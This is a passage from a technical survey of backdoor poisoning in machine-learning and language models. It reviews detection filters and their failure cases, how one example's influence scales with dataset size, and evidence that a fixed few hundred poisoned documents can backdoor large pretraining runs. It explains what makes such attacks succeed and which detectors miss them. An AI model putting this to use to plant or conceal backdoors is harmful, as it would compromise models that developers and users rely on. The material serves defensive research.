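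SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, rescales the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, this divides the horizontal coordinates by 10 and the vertical ones by 1, the standard deviations of the clean data. Both clean variances are then 1, but the mixed data has a vertical variance of about 7.8, so the leading direction points at the poison.

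The defender has only the mixed data, whose vertical standard deviation is about 2.8 because the poison has inflated it. Dividing by 2.8 would reduce the vertical variance to 1 and remove the sign of the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust method to estimate the clean covariance. This method limits how far a small group of unusual points can shift the estimate, much as the median limits the effect of one extreme value.

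*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses constructed examples to show that the filter needs both whitening and a robust covariance estimate. Without whitening, the filter can use a direction along which the poisoned examples are near the centre of the clean ones, so it removes clean examples and leaves a higher share of poison. After whitening with an ordinary covariance estimate, all directions have the same variance, so the leading one is effectively random.

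SPECTRE's last step is to compute each example's quantum entropy (QUE) score. The score sums the example's squared coordinates after whitening, with more weight on directions where the variance is still unusually large. At one extreme of its settings, the score uses only the leading direction, as spectral signatures do.

Even a robust estimate can't separate groups whose features overlap. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE failed to separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10 and was unreliable across the datasets tested. The attack targets dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples.

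### The spread of a single gradient

A filter can also look for unusual structure within one example's gradient. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model fine-tuning. It runs before fine-tuning starts, when the model hasn't yet learned the backdoor, so it avoids the small gradients that probably weakened plain gradient products in the backdoor tests on Qwen.

For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This gradient is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each feature of the internal state. To save time, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the rows and of the columns. It then calculates the 16 largest singular values σ_1, …, σ_16, which measure how strongly the gradient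 acts along its main directions, and divides each by their total:

p_j = σ_j / (σ_1 + … + σ_16)

The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

score = −(Σ_j p_j log p_j) / log 16

If one direction has all the weight, the score is 0. Two equally weighted directions give 0.25, four give 0.5, and sixteen give 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. A poisoned example has to preserve normal behaviour and also link the trigger to the attacker's response, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

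The filter plots the distribution of scores across the dataset and sets its threshold in the valley between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups. If it finds no clear valley, it sets the threshold to 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama-2-7B, using four question-answering datasets and a poison rate of 10%. They tried four kinds of trigger: rare tokens such as "cf", a fixed sentence, different words spread over several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. The table compares GradSentry with GraCeFul, which clusters the gradients of all the examples. Each range covers the four triggers, and the precision figures were calculated from the published recall and F1.

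| Dataset | GradSentry recall | GradSentry precision | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 54–58% | 89–90% | 100% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | over 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99% | 99–100% | 100% |
| NQ | 100% | 95% | 98–100% | 100% |

GradSentry caught every poisoned example but also flagged some clean ones, mostly on WebQA. GraCeFul flagged no clean examples but missed about a tenth of the poison on that dataset. When Zhao and colleagues varied the poison rate from 1% to 90%, GradSentry's recall stayed at 100%, although its average F1 fell to 82% at rates of 5% or less. The clustering methods did much worse at the lowest and highest rates, where one of the two groups is too small to form a stable cluster or the poison outnumbers the clean data.

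The choice of layer mattered a lot. On the best of the middle layers, the filter had a recall of 100% and an F1 of 18.18%, the same as flagging the entire dataset at a 10% poison rate. A better threshold on that layer would have raised F1 to 95%. The scores therefore separated poisoned from clean examples, but the automatic threshold was in the wrong place.

A simpler possible explanation for the high scores is the length of the text the model is trained to produce. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient of the final layer as a sum with one term for each token in that text, and each term has only one non-zero singular value. A gradient built from T tokens therefore has at most T non-zero singular values, so its score can't exceed log T / log 16. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, a two-token answer scores at most 0.25, and an answer needs at least seven tokens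 to score above 0.7.

All four attacks taught the model to produce the same long phrase inviting the reader to click a malicious link. Answers to factual questions are often only a few words, so the extra phrase alone could explain much of the difference. If so, the filter would probably miss a backdoor that swaps one short answer for another or changes a single letter at the end of a long explanation.

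### Subtracting what trusted examples explain

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use trusted examples to separate ordinary variation from the effect of a trigger. They first train an image classifier on the suspect data. For each training picture, they then find the weighted average of the features of trusted pictures from the same class that is closest to the picture's own features. The weights can't be negative and must add to 1. Subtracting this average from the picture's features leaves a residual, the part that the trusted pictures don't explain.

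Suppose that two trusted pictures have the features (2, 0) and (4, 0). A training picture at (3, 5) is best matched by their midpoint, (3, 0), so its residual is (0, 5). A large residual isn't enough to condemn the picture, because the trusted set may simply contain nothing like it. A rare dog breed could look like this. SCR therefore looks for many residuals that point the same way:

1. In each class, fit a mixture of two groups of residuals, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u.
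2. Keep only the classes whose shift is unusually large compared with those of the other classes.
3. In those classes, score each picture by how far its residual extends in the direction of u.
4. Calculate the same score for each trusted picture, reconstructing it from the other trusted pictures in its class, and use these scores to set the threshold.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or the poison rate, but does need 30 trusted, correctly labelled pictures per class. That is 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Detection was worse with very small trusted sets, and recall improved little beyond about 30 pictures per class.

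The method found nearly all the poison in tests with twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran SPECTRE and gave it the target class and the number of poisoned pictures. They also tested the method from *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which needs no clean data. Hou and colleagues had noticed that different attacks separate poisoned from clean examples in different layers, so FLARE combines unusual activations from all the hidden layers and looks for a tight cluster. The table gives average recall.

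| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 30 trusted pictures per class |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | Target class and poison count |
| FLARE | 41.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% | None |

FLARE's averages combine very different results on individual attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 97% of the poison from four of the twelve attacks, 88% from one and less than 10% from the other seven. These results come from a team comparing its own method with older ones, including FLARE, whereas Hou and colleagues report that FLARE worked against 22 attacks in their own tests.

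SCR flagged a small share of the clean pictures, but these could still outnumber the poisoned ones because poison was rare. In one CIFAR-10 test, it caught all 500 poisoned pictures and also flagged 1.12% of the clean ones, or about 550, so its precision was roughly 47%. It flagged nothing on datasets without poison.

Yang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. When they skipped the comparison between classes, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean pictures, because it could find some shared direction in every class. When they scored pictures by the size of the residual instead of its direction, average recall fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100. The comparison between classes assumes that the attacker targets only one class. If the attacker targeted many, the poisoned classes might no longer stand out.

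*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* uses a related idea to test a trained model. For each class, it searches for an input that the model strongly assigns to that class but that shares few features with known clean examples of the class. Finding such an input suggests that a backdoor targets that class.

### A failure on code

Training data for code-completion models has no class labels to divide it by. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) applied spectral signatures to the fine-tuning data of a 350-million-parameter code model. They averaged the model's last hidden layer over all tokens in a piece of code, and split longer files into chunks.

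In most of these attacks, the trigger is a line that already appears in the victim's files, such as a licence notice, and the model learns to suggest an insecure function after it. The poisoned files don't contain the insecure code. The model learns from them a rule for turning a word in the trigger into a word in the suggestion, so the insecure function appears only when the real trigger does. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, found none of the planted vulnerabilities.

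Spectral signatures did fairly well against these attacks. Removing the 2% of the data with the highest scores caught more than half of the poison in each case, and removing about 3% caught 80%, with precision between 62% and 82%. Finding the last few poisoned files could be much harder, and for one attack, catching them all would have required removing 85% of the data.

In another attack, prompt indexing, the trigger contains two numbers that specify which words the model should copy from a nearby line. The top 2% contained only 31% of the poison. To catch 80%, the defender would have had to remove at least 60% of the data according to the paper's text, or 67% according to its table. The table's figure fits the reported precision of 3%. Removing 67% at random would catch about 67% of the poison, so the filter was only slightly better than chance by that point. Some poisoned files stood out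 clearly, but the rest looked much like clean ones.

Two things could explain this failure, which was the filter's worst result. Each poisoned file trains the model to copy different words, so the files may not share a direction in the features. The model had also barely learned the attack. With a 2% poison rate, the attack succeeded at most 23% of the time on the 350-million-parameter model, and Rubel and colleagues raised the poison rate to 10% for their main test of the attack. Spectral signatures rely on training to make the trigger prominent in the features, so they may miss a backdoor the model hasn't learned well.

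Results in other work on code also depend heavily on the features and settings. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that F1 rose with the number of poisoned examples on two models, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. But adding more poison doesn't help the filter if a model's features don't separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 configurations of the filter, varying the number of leading directions, the model that supplied the features and the share of data removed. Another configuration did better than the usual one in two thirds of the attack scenarios, judged by whether the backdoor survived retraining. No configuration was best in all of them, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily tell which to use. Earlier researchers had found that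 ten or more leading directions worked better on code than one, but Rubel and colleagues saw no significant gain in precision from using more than one.

### How much data the filters have handled

None of these tests used a dataset the size of a pretraining corpus. The tests of spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCR used image datasets with at most 100,000 training images. Rubel and colleagues used about 3 gigabytes of Python code, perhaps a billion tokens, while Souly and colleagues' smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry only on fine-tuning data and list pretraining as future work.

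The main obstacle to using GradSentry is that it needs a model that can already do the task. A developer starting a new pretraining run would have to use one from an earlier project. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so scoring a million short examples would take between 6 and 14 hours on similar hardware.

Spectral signatures need a model that has already learned the backdoor. For a pretraining corpus, that means doing a full training run before filtering, or hoping that a smaller model learns the same backdoor. SCR also needs class labels, which web text doesn't have.

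Dividing the data by class also makes poison easier to find, because poison can make up a much larger share of one class than of the whole dataset. The lowest poison rate in SCR's main tests was 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-100, but those 50 made up 10% of their class.

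## How fast does the influence of one example shrink as the dataset grows?

To a first approximation, an example's effect on a trained model and the angle by which it turns a principal subspace both shrink in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. Measurements on small models roughly agree, although the rate differs between examples. Random variation between training runs doesn't shrink in the same way, so as the dataset grows, detecting the effect by retraining soon takes an impractical number of runs.

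### Where the 1/n rule comes from

The influence function estimates that deleting example i changes the parameters by H⁻¹∇ℓ_i(θ̂), where H is the curvature of the total loss. The total loss is a sum over n examples, so its curvature grows as the dataset does. The average loss divides that sum by n, which gives each example a weight of 1/n. If H̄ is the curvature of the average loss, then H = nH̄ and the estimate becomes

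change in θ ≈ (1/n) H̄⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂)

If new examples come from the same source as the old ones, H̄ approaches a constant matrix, much as a sample mean approaches the population mean. The trained parameters also settle, and so does the gradient of example i. Only the factor 1/n keeps shrinking, because more examples now constrain the parameters, so the influence of example i falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

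Fisher, Liu and colleagues prove in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* that this happens for a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression. Once the dataset is large enough, the curvature is very probably between a quarter of and three times its limiting value. The squared error in H̄⁻¹∇ℓ_i then falls roughly as 1/n, so a hundred times as much data makes the error about ten times smaller.

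In the sample-mean example, suppose the value of 100 is now among 9,999 zeros instead of 99. Removing it moves the mean by 0.01, compared with 1 in the smaller dataset. Removing one of the zeros moves the mean by about 0.000001, so the 100 has 9,999 times the influence of a zero, up from 99 times. This ratio grew only because the other values are identical and the mean moved closer to them. If they had a standard deviation of 1, the 100 would have roughly 100 times the influence of a typical value at either dataset size.

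The rule requires a stable optimum. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that a loss with many minima can meet this requirement, as long as training settles in one and stays there when an example's weight changes slightly. If training ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, a tiny change in weight can change the parameters a lot. The rule also needs many other examples to constrain the parameters in the direction example i pulls them, because an example that alone determines a coefficient keeps its full effect on it however much other data is added.

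### Why the effect on a loss can shrink faster

The change in parameters can affect a loss in different ways. If we use the mean to predict a new value of 5, the squared error for a dataset of 100 values is 16 when the value 100 is included and 25 when it is left out, a difference of 9. With 10,000 values, the difference is about 0.1, roughly a hundredth as large.

If the new value is instead 0, as the clean data predict, the difference in squared error falls from 1 to 0.0001. The squared error is flat at its minimum, so a small shift in the mean barely changes it.

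Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, prove a general version for models that minimise a smooth convex loss. They measure how much a model improves when one example is added to a dataset of k others. This improvement shrinks as 1/k if the performance measure has a nonzero gradient at the parameters training converges to, and at least as fast as 1/k^1.5 if the gradient there is zero.

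A model's average loss on new data from the same source is flat at those parameters, so one example's effect on general performance should fade faster than 1/k. The loss on a particular prompt usually isn't flat there, so 1/n is probably the better guide for a defender who has caught a bad output and uses it as the query.

For linear regression, Covert and colleagues find that the average contribution to the loss on new data is about

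(2σ² − ε²) xᵀΣ⁻¹x / k²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, ε is the error in this example's own label, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is larger for examples with unusual features. An example with a perfect label contributes 2σ² times that term, and one whose label is off by three standard deviations contributes −7σ² times it. The harm from the bad label is therefore 3.5 times the benefit from a perfect one. More data shrinks both contributions by the same factor, so the harmful example stays harmful and keeps its rank.

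### A scaling law for single examples

Real contributions don't all shrink at the same rate. Covert and colleagues propose that each example z has its own law:

average contribution of z ≈ c(z) / k^α(z)

The coefficient c(z) sets the size of the contribution and is negative for a harmful example. The exponent α(z) sets how fast the contribution shrinks. On a log-log plot, the law predicts a straight line for each example, and a larger exponent makes the line steeper.

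To test this, they took 1,000 IMDB film reviews and ten dataset sizes between 100 and 1,000. For each review and size, they drew 1,000 random datasets and measured how much adding the review changed the test loss, making ten million measurements in total. This was feasible because the model was logistic regression on features that an existing language model had already computed.

Covert and colleagues ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 and MiniBooNE, a dataset of particle-physics measurements. They also tried small neural networks and support vector machines, classifiers that depend only on the examples nearest the boundary between classes. Contributions to these models were noisier, so they used 200 examples and 5,000 random datasets per size. The table gives R², the share of the variation in average contributions across examples and sizes that the fitted lines explain.

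| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| IMDB | 0.985 | 0.956 | 0.946 |

The fit is very good, although the R² values somewhat overstate it. Covert and colleagues fitted each line with its own slope and height, then calculated R² on the same averages they had used for the fit. Most of the examples that fitted badly had contributions close to zero, where noise matters most, and the fit improved as they averaged over more random datasets.

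Predicting contributions at dataset sizes beyond the fitted range is harder. For logistic regression on the film reviews, Covert and colleagues fitted the law between 100 and 1,000 examples and extrapolated to datasets up to ten times larger. The predicted and measured contributions remained well correlated, but R² fell quickly beyond 1,000 examples because the real contributions shrank faster than predicted. The law was therefore better at ranking the reviews than at predicting how much each would contribute. A corpus with millions of documents would require a far longer extrapolation.

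The exponents were most often between 1 and 1.5, which means that a tenfold increase in data shrinks an example's contribution by a factor of 10 to 32. For logistic regression, examples near the boundary between classes tended to have lower exponents. Covert and colleagues suggest that every example helps to locate the boundary when there is little data, but only nearby examples still help to refine it once the dataset is large.

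The exponent also depends on the model. The correlation of the exponents between pairs of model types ranged from −0.04 to 0.50, so an example whose contribution fades slowly in one model may fade quickly in another.

### Rankings that change with size

If two examples have different exponents, the one that matters more in a small dataset can matter less in a large one. Suppose example A has c = 1 and α = 1, and example B has c = 10 and α = 1.5. Their contributions are equal when k = 100.

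| Other examples (k) | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.08 | B, by 2 times |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | A, by 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | A, by 100 times |

Covert and colleagues found many such crossings in their data and checked whether they matter in practice. From a pool of 1,000 film reviews, they used the law to predict which 20 would be most useful for a dataset of 100 and which 20 would be most useful for a dataset of 1,000. They added each set to random datasets of both sizes and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

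In datasets of 100, the reviews chosen for that size raised accuracy by 2.22 percentage points, while those chosen for datasets of 1,000 raised it by 0.88, slightly less than random picks did. In datasets of 1,000, the reviews chosen for that size did better, with a gain of 0.13 points compared with 0.06 for those chosen for datasets of 100. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, but the differences on MiniBooNE were small.

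These results suggest that the examples with the most influence in a small sample of a corpus could differ from those with the most influence in the whole corpus. This matters for a defender who measures influence in a sample to save time.

### Seed noise and the distribution of trained models

Retraining without an example can fail to reveal a real effect because of seed noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, which the dataset determines. Removing an example shifts that distribution slightly, but retraining once gives only one draw from it. They call predicting such shifts distributional training data attribution.

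One experiment used a small neural network trained to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements. It compared two ways of finding how removing a single example changes the network's prediction for one fixed query. The first was to remove the example and retrain with many seeds. The second was to estimate the change with unrolled differentiation, which works out how a small change in one example's weight would alter every step of training.

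Across individual runs, the correlation between the estimated and actual predictions was close to zero. But when Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged the predictions for each removed example over more seeds, up into the hundreds, the correlation between these averages approached 0.9. Seed noise had hidden how good the estimates were. However, the network was small, and they used only one query.

An example can also change how much the models vary between seeds. In a toy regression, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much less consistent. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random groups of examples from the concrete data by their effect on the average and by their effect on the variance. The top 10% of the two rankings shared only 8% of their groups, about what chance would produce. A filter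 that looks only at average effects could miss examples that make training less predictable.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how much noise lowers a measured correlation. Let λ be the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the change in the data, and let R be the number of runs averaged for each change. Then

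measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For models trained on random subsets of the data, which differ by many examples, the estimated λ was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on a small set of Wikipedia text. With one run per subset, even a perfect estimator would therefore score only about 0.48 on the images and 0.85 on the text.

Removing a single example has a much smaller effect, so λ is much larger. If the effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.0001 and the seed noise is 0.01, λ is 10,000. A perfect estimator would then have a correlation with the measured effects of about 0.01 using one run per example and 0.07 using fifty. Low agreement with leave-one-out retraining is weak evidence about an estimator's quality unless the researchers also measured the noise.

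Vary and colleagues estimate λ from repeated runs and correct for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer runs. The correction helps judge an estimator across many changes to the data, but it doesn't show the effect of any particular example.

### How many runs it takes to see one example

Suppose that removing an example changes a query's loss by 1/n and that the standard deviation between seeds is 0.01. A researcher trains R models with the example and R without it, all with different seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.01 × √(2/R). For the effect to equal two standard errors, the researcher needs

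R = 8 × 0.01² × n²

| Dataset size (n) | Effect of one example | Runs with the example, and again without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 80,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 800 million |

A hundred times as much data makes the effect a hundred times smaller, and detecting it takes 10,000 times as many runs.

A more influential example is much easier to detect. If its effect were 100/n, 8 runs of each kind would be enough at n = 10,000, and 80,000 of each kind at n = 1,000,000. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats in the loss between repeated runs of small language models. With noise that low, the 80,000 runs would fall to about 10,400, although the loss on a single query may vary more between runs.

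Researchers rarely try to measure one example's average effect, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a stable estimate may require an extremely large number of training runs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) instead retrained on random subsets in its CIFAR-10 tests, and every attribution method scored better when the set of examples under study was smaller.

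The number of runs needed grows as n² if the noise stays the same as the dataset grows. But in the experiments by Covert and colleagues, the variance of an example's contribution fell as the dataset grew. For neural networks and support vector machines, it mostly fell at a rate between 1/k and 1/k². The number of runs needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. If the effect and the variance both fall as 1/k, a hundred times as much data requires only a hundred times as many runs. If the variance instead falls as 1/k², the number of runs doesn't grow.

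That comparison is more favourable than the one in the table, because Covert and colleagues measured the example's contribution by training on each random dataset with and without it. Much of the variation that affects both models cancels out. Their networks were also tiny, and it isn't clear that the noise in a large network would fall as quickly.

### What pairing the seeds changes

A researcher can remove some of the noise by training both models in a comparison with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. A seed that produces a high loss in one model will tend to produce a high loss in the other, so the difference between their losses will vary less.

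If the two losses have correlation r across seeds, the number of pairs needed is (1 − r) times the number in the table. With r = 0.99, that is 800 pairs at n = 10,000 and 8 million at n = 1,000,000. Pairing saves a lot of computation, but the number of pairs still grows with n² unless paired models become more alike as the dataset grows. In a convex model with a single minimum, trained to that minimum, the seed makes no difference and one pair is enough. In a neural network, a small difference early in training can grow, so r may stay well below 1.

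Li and colleagues paired the runs in their leave-one-out test of LoRIF, but they still averaged over 50 seeds. Pairing isn't essential if there are enough runs. For example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues chose the seeds for the original and retrained models independently in their concrete experiment.

Another approach is to start from the trained model, remove the example and continue training. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tracked the test loss during this extra training. The loss changed smoothly for a tiny network trained on a dataset of 150 flowers, but jumped sharply for a network with 128 units trained on handwritten digits, which suggests that the larger network had left its original minimum. If so, the final difference in loss includes the effect of moving to a new minimum, which could be much larger than the effect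 of removing the example.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the individual scaling law on language models. Covert and colleagues used simple models with a fixed number of parameters and left large-scale deep learning to future work. Language model developers usually add parameters as they add data, and they often stop training well before the loss reaches a minimum. Either practice could change how fast an example's influence shrinks.

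Ordinary scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the dataset grows, provide some indirect evidence. If the loss with n examples is above its floor by b/n^γ, where b and γ are constants, then one more example lowers the loss by about bγ/n^(γ+1) on average, as Covert and colleagues note. With γ = 0.3, a hundred times as much data would make this average reduction about 400 times smaller. But this is the average example's effect on overall loss, and a poisoned document's effect on a prompt with the trigger could shrink at a different rate.

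The derivation of the 1/n rule requires influence estimates to settle as the sample grows, and Fisher and colleagues tested whether they do. The error fell with sample size when they fine-tuned a language model to answer factual questions, but not when GPT-2 continued passages from Wikipedia. They averaged over only five data points in each test, so both results are weak evidence.

The closest work on pretraining is *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026). It tracked the contributions of training examples in six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. In five of the six, the average contribution was highest in the middle of training. If contributions depended only on how much data the model had already seen, they should have been highest at the start. However, the paper compares stages of training rather than finished models trained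 on datasets of different sizes, so it doesn't test the scaling law.

Covert and colleagues also suggest studying how the value of a fixed group of examples changes as the rest of the dataset grows. That would be closer to a poisoning attack, in which the attacker adds a set number of documents to a corpus of any size.

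## Why can a few hundred poisoned documents still work in a very large corpus?

In pretraining experiments with up to 260 billion tokens, a fixed number of poisoned documents kept working as the corpus grew, even though we might expect them to stop working eventually if one example's influence shrinks roughly as 1/n. The likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to change how the model responds to it.

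### Poison count and poison rate in pretraining

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common guideline for using a computing budget well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

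The trigger was meant to make a model write gibberish. Each model continued 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. The rise was above 200 for every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The table compares the smallest and largest models at the standard amount of data. The shares are based on the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

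| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 100 | 0.0014% | Failed |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | Worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 100 | 0.00006% | Failed |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Worked |

The attack failed in the first row and worked in the last, although the first row's poison rate is nearly nine times as high. The poison count, not the poison rate, therefore predicts success here. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, when the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

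However, the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset some of the dilution of the poison by clean data. At a fixed model size, the amount of data varied only fourfold. The result is therefore strong evidence about what happens when developers scale models and data together, but weaker evidence that clean data has no effect of its own.

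In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used the same model throughout, a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on data with a different backdoor, which switches the output from English to German. When they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

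They also inserted the poison after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 steps of clean training. With the same learning rate, four fully poisoned batches were enough each time, so the earlier clean training didn't make the backdoor noticeably harder to learn.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more data

Fine-tuning let Souly and colleagues vary the dataset size more widely while keeping the model fixed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. In the German test, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. If only the poison rate mattered, the largest dataset would have needed a hundred times as many poisoned examples as the smallest.

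The learning rate made a bigger difference. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning-rate setting sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 90 to 20.

The number of poisoned examples needed is only nearly constant. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to predict attack success from the number of poisoned examples and the dataset size, n. In their formula for the Llama results, the number needed grows roughly as log log n. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. For the Pythia pretraining results, they found a formula that didn't involve n. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so extrapolating to much larger datasets is risky.

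### Fading, and harder behaviours

Clean data has more effect when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three set-ups were too few to show a clear pattern. In a fine-tuning test with all the poison at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

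Training that directly contradicted the backdoor weakened it faster. After about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, its success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo was below 30%. A longer round of the same training brought the rate on Pythia almost to zero. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the full training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

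The behaviours they tested were also simple. A model can write gibberish or switch languages without planning or adapting to the user's task. The experiments don't establish whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder case by pretraining models on 100 billion tokens and then using clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. An attack counts as a success if the agent produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt.

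| Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 1.4% |

Even 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, rarely worked. The behaviour was more complex and had to survive further training, and either could explain the lower success. Every run used a corpus of the same size, so the poison count and poison rate fell together and the results can't separate their effects. With only one seed per rate and about 1,000 test prompts, the small rise at the lowest rate is probably noise, as Hu and colleagues also conclude.

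### A regression with one trigger feature

A small regression shows how a backdoor can resist dilution. Each example has a trigger feature that equals 1 for the m poisoned examples and 0 for the rest. The model is trained to predict 1 for the poisoned examples and 0 for the clean ones, where 1 represents the attacker's behaviour. If no other feature separates the two groups, the model's prediction is a weight w times the trigger feature. The trigger has no effect when w is 0 and its full effect when w is 1.

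Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It chooses w to minimise

m(1 − w)² + λw²

The first term is the squared error on the poisoned examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The clean examples don't appear because their trigger feature is 0, so the model predicts 0 for them whatever the value of w. Setting the slope to zero gives

w = m / (m + λ)

With m = 250 and λ = 10, the weight w is 250/260, or about 0.96. The formula doesn't include the dataset size n, so w is the same with a thousand clean examples or a billion.

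This is consistent with the 1/n rule, which holds only when added data constrain the parameters that an example affects. Here, clean examples add no curvature in the direction of w, so only the poison and the penalty determine w.

Dilution returns if the penalty λ grows with the dataset, for example if λ rises from 10 to 1,000 when the corpus becomes a hundred times larger.

| Poisoned examples | w when λ = 10 | w when λ = 1,000 |
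|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 25,000 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

The attacker now needs 25,000 poisoned examples to get the weight that 250 gave before. In general, if λ = cn for some constant c, then w = (m/n) / (m/n + c), which depends only on the poison rate m/n.

The experiments with language models look more like the case with a fixed λ, but this regression only illustrates the idea and proves nothing about them. A language model has no single weight for a trigger, and the value λ = 10 is arbitrary. The regression also has no threshold. At λ = 10, 100 poisoned examples give a weight of 0.91, whereas the attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. A network's behaviour must therefore respond more sharply to the poison count than w does.

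The formula also does not account for the order of the examples. If the model were trained on them one at a time, only the penalty would change w after the last poisoned example, slowly pulling it back towards 0. That resembles the fading in Pythia, although in a real network clean training can also overwrite a backdoor because the same parameters serve many purposes.

### Why removing one poisoned example changes so little

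The same regression shows that a strong backdoor can depend very little on any one poisoned example. Removing one of the 250 reduces the weight from 250/260 to 249/259, a change of about 0.00015, whereas removing all of them reduces it by 0.96.

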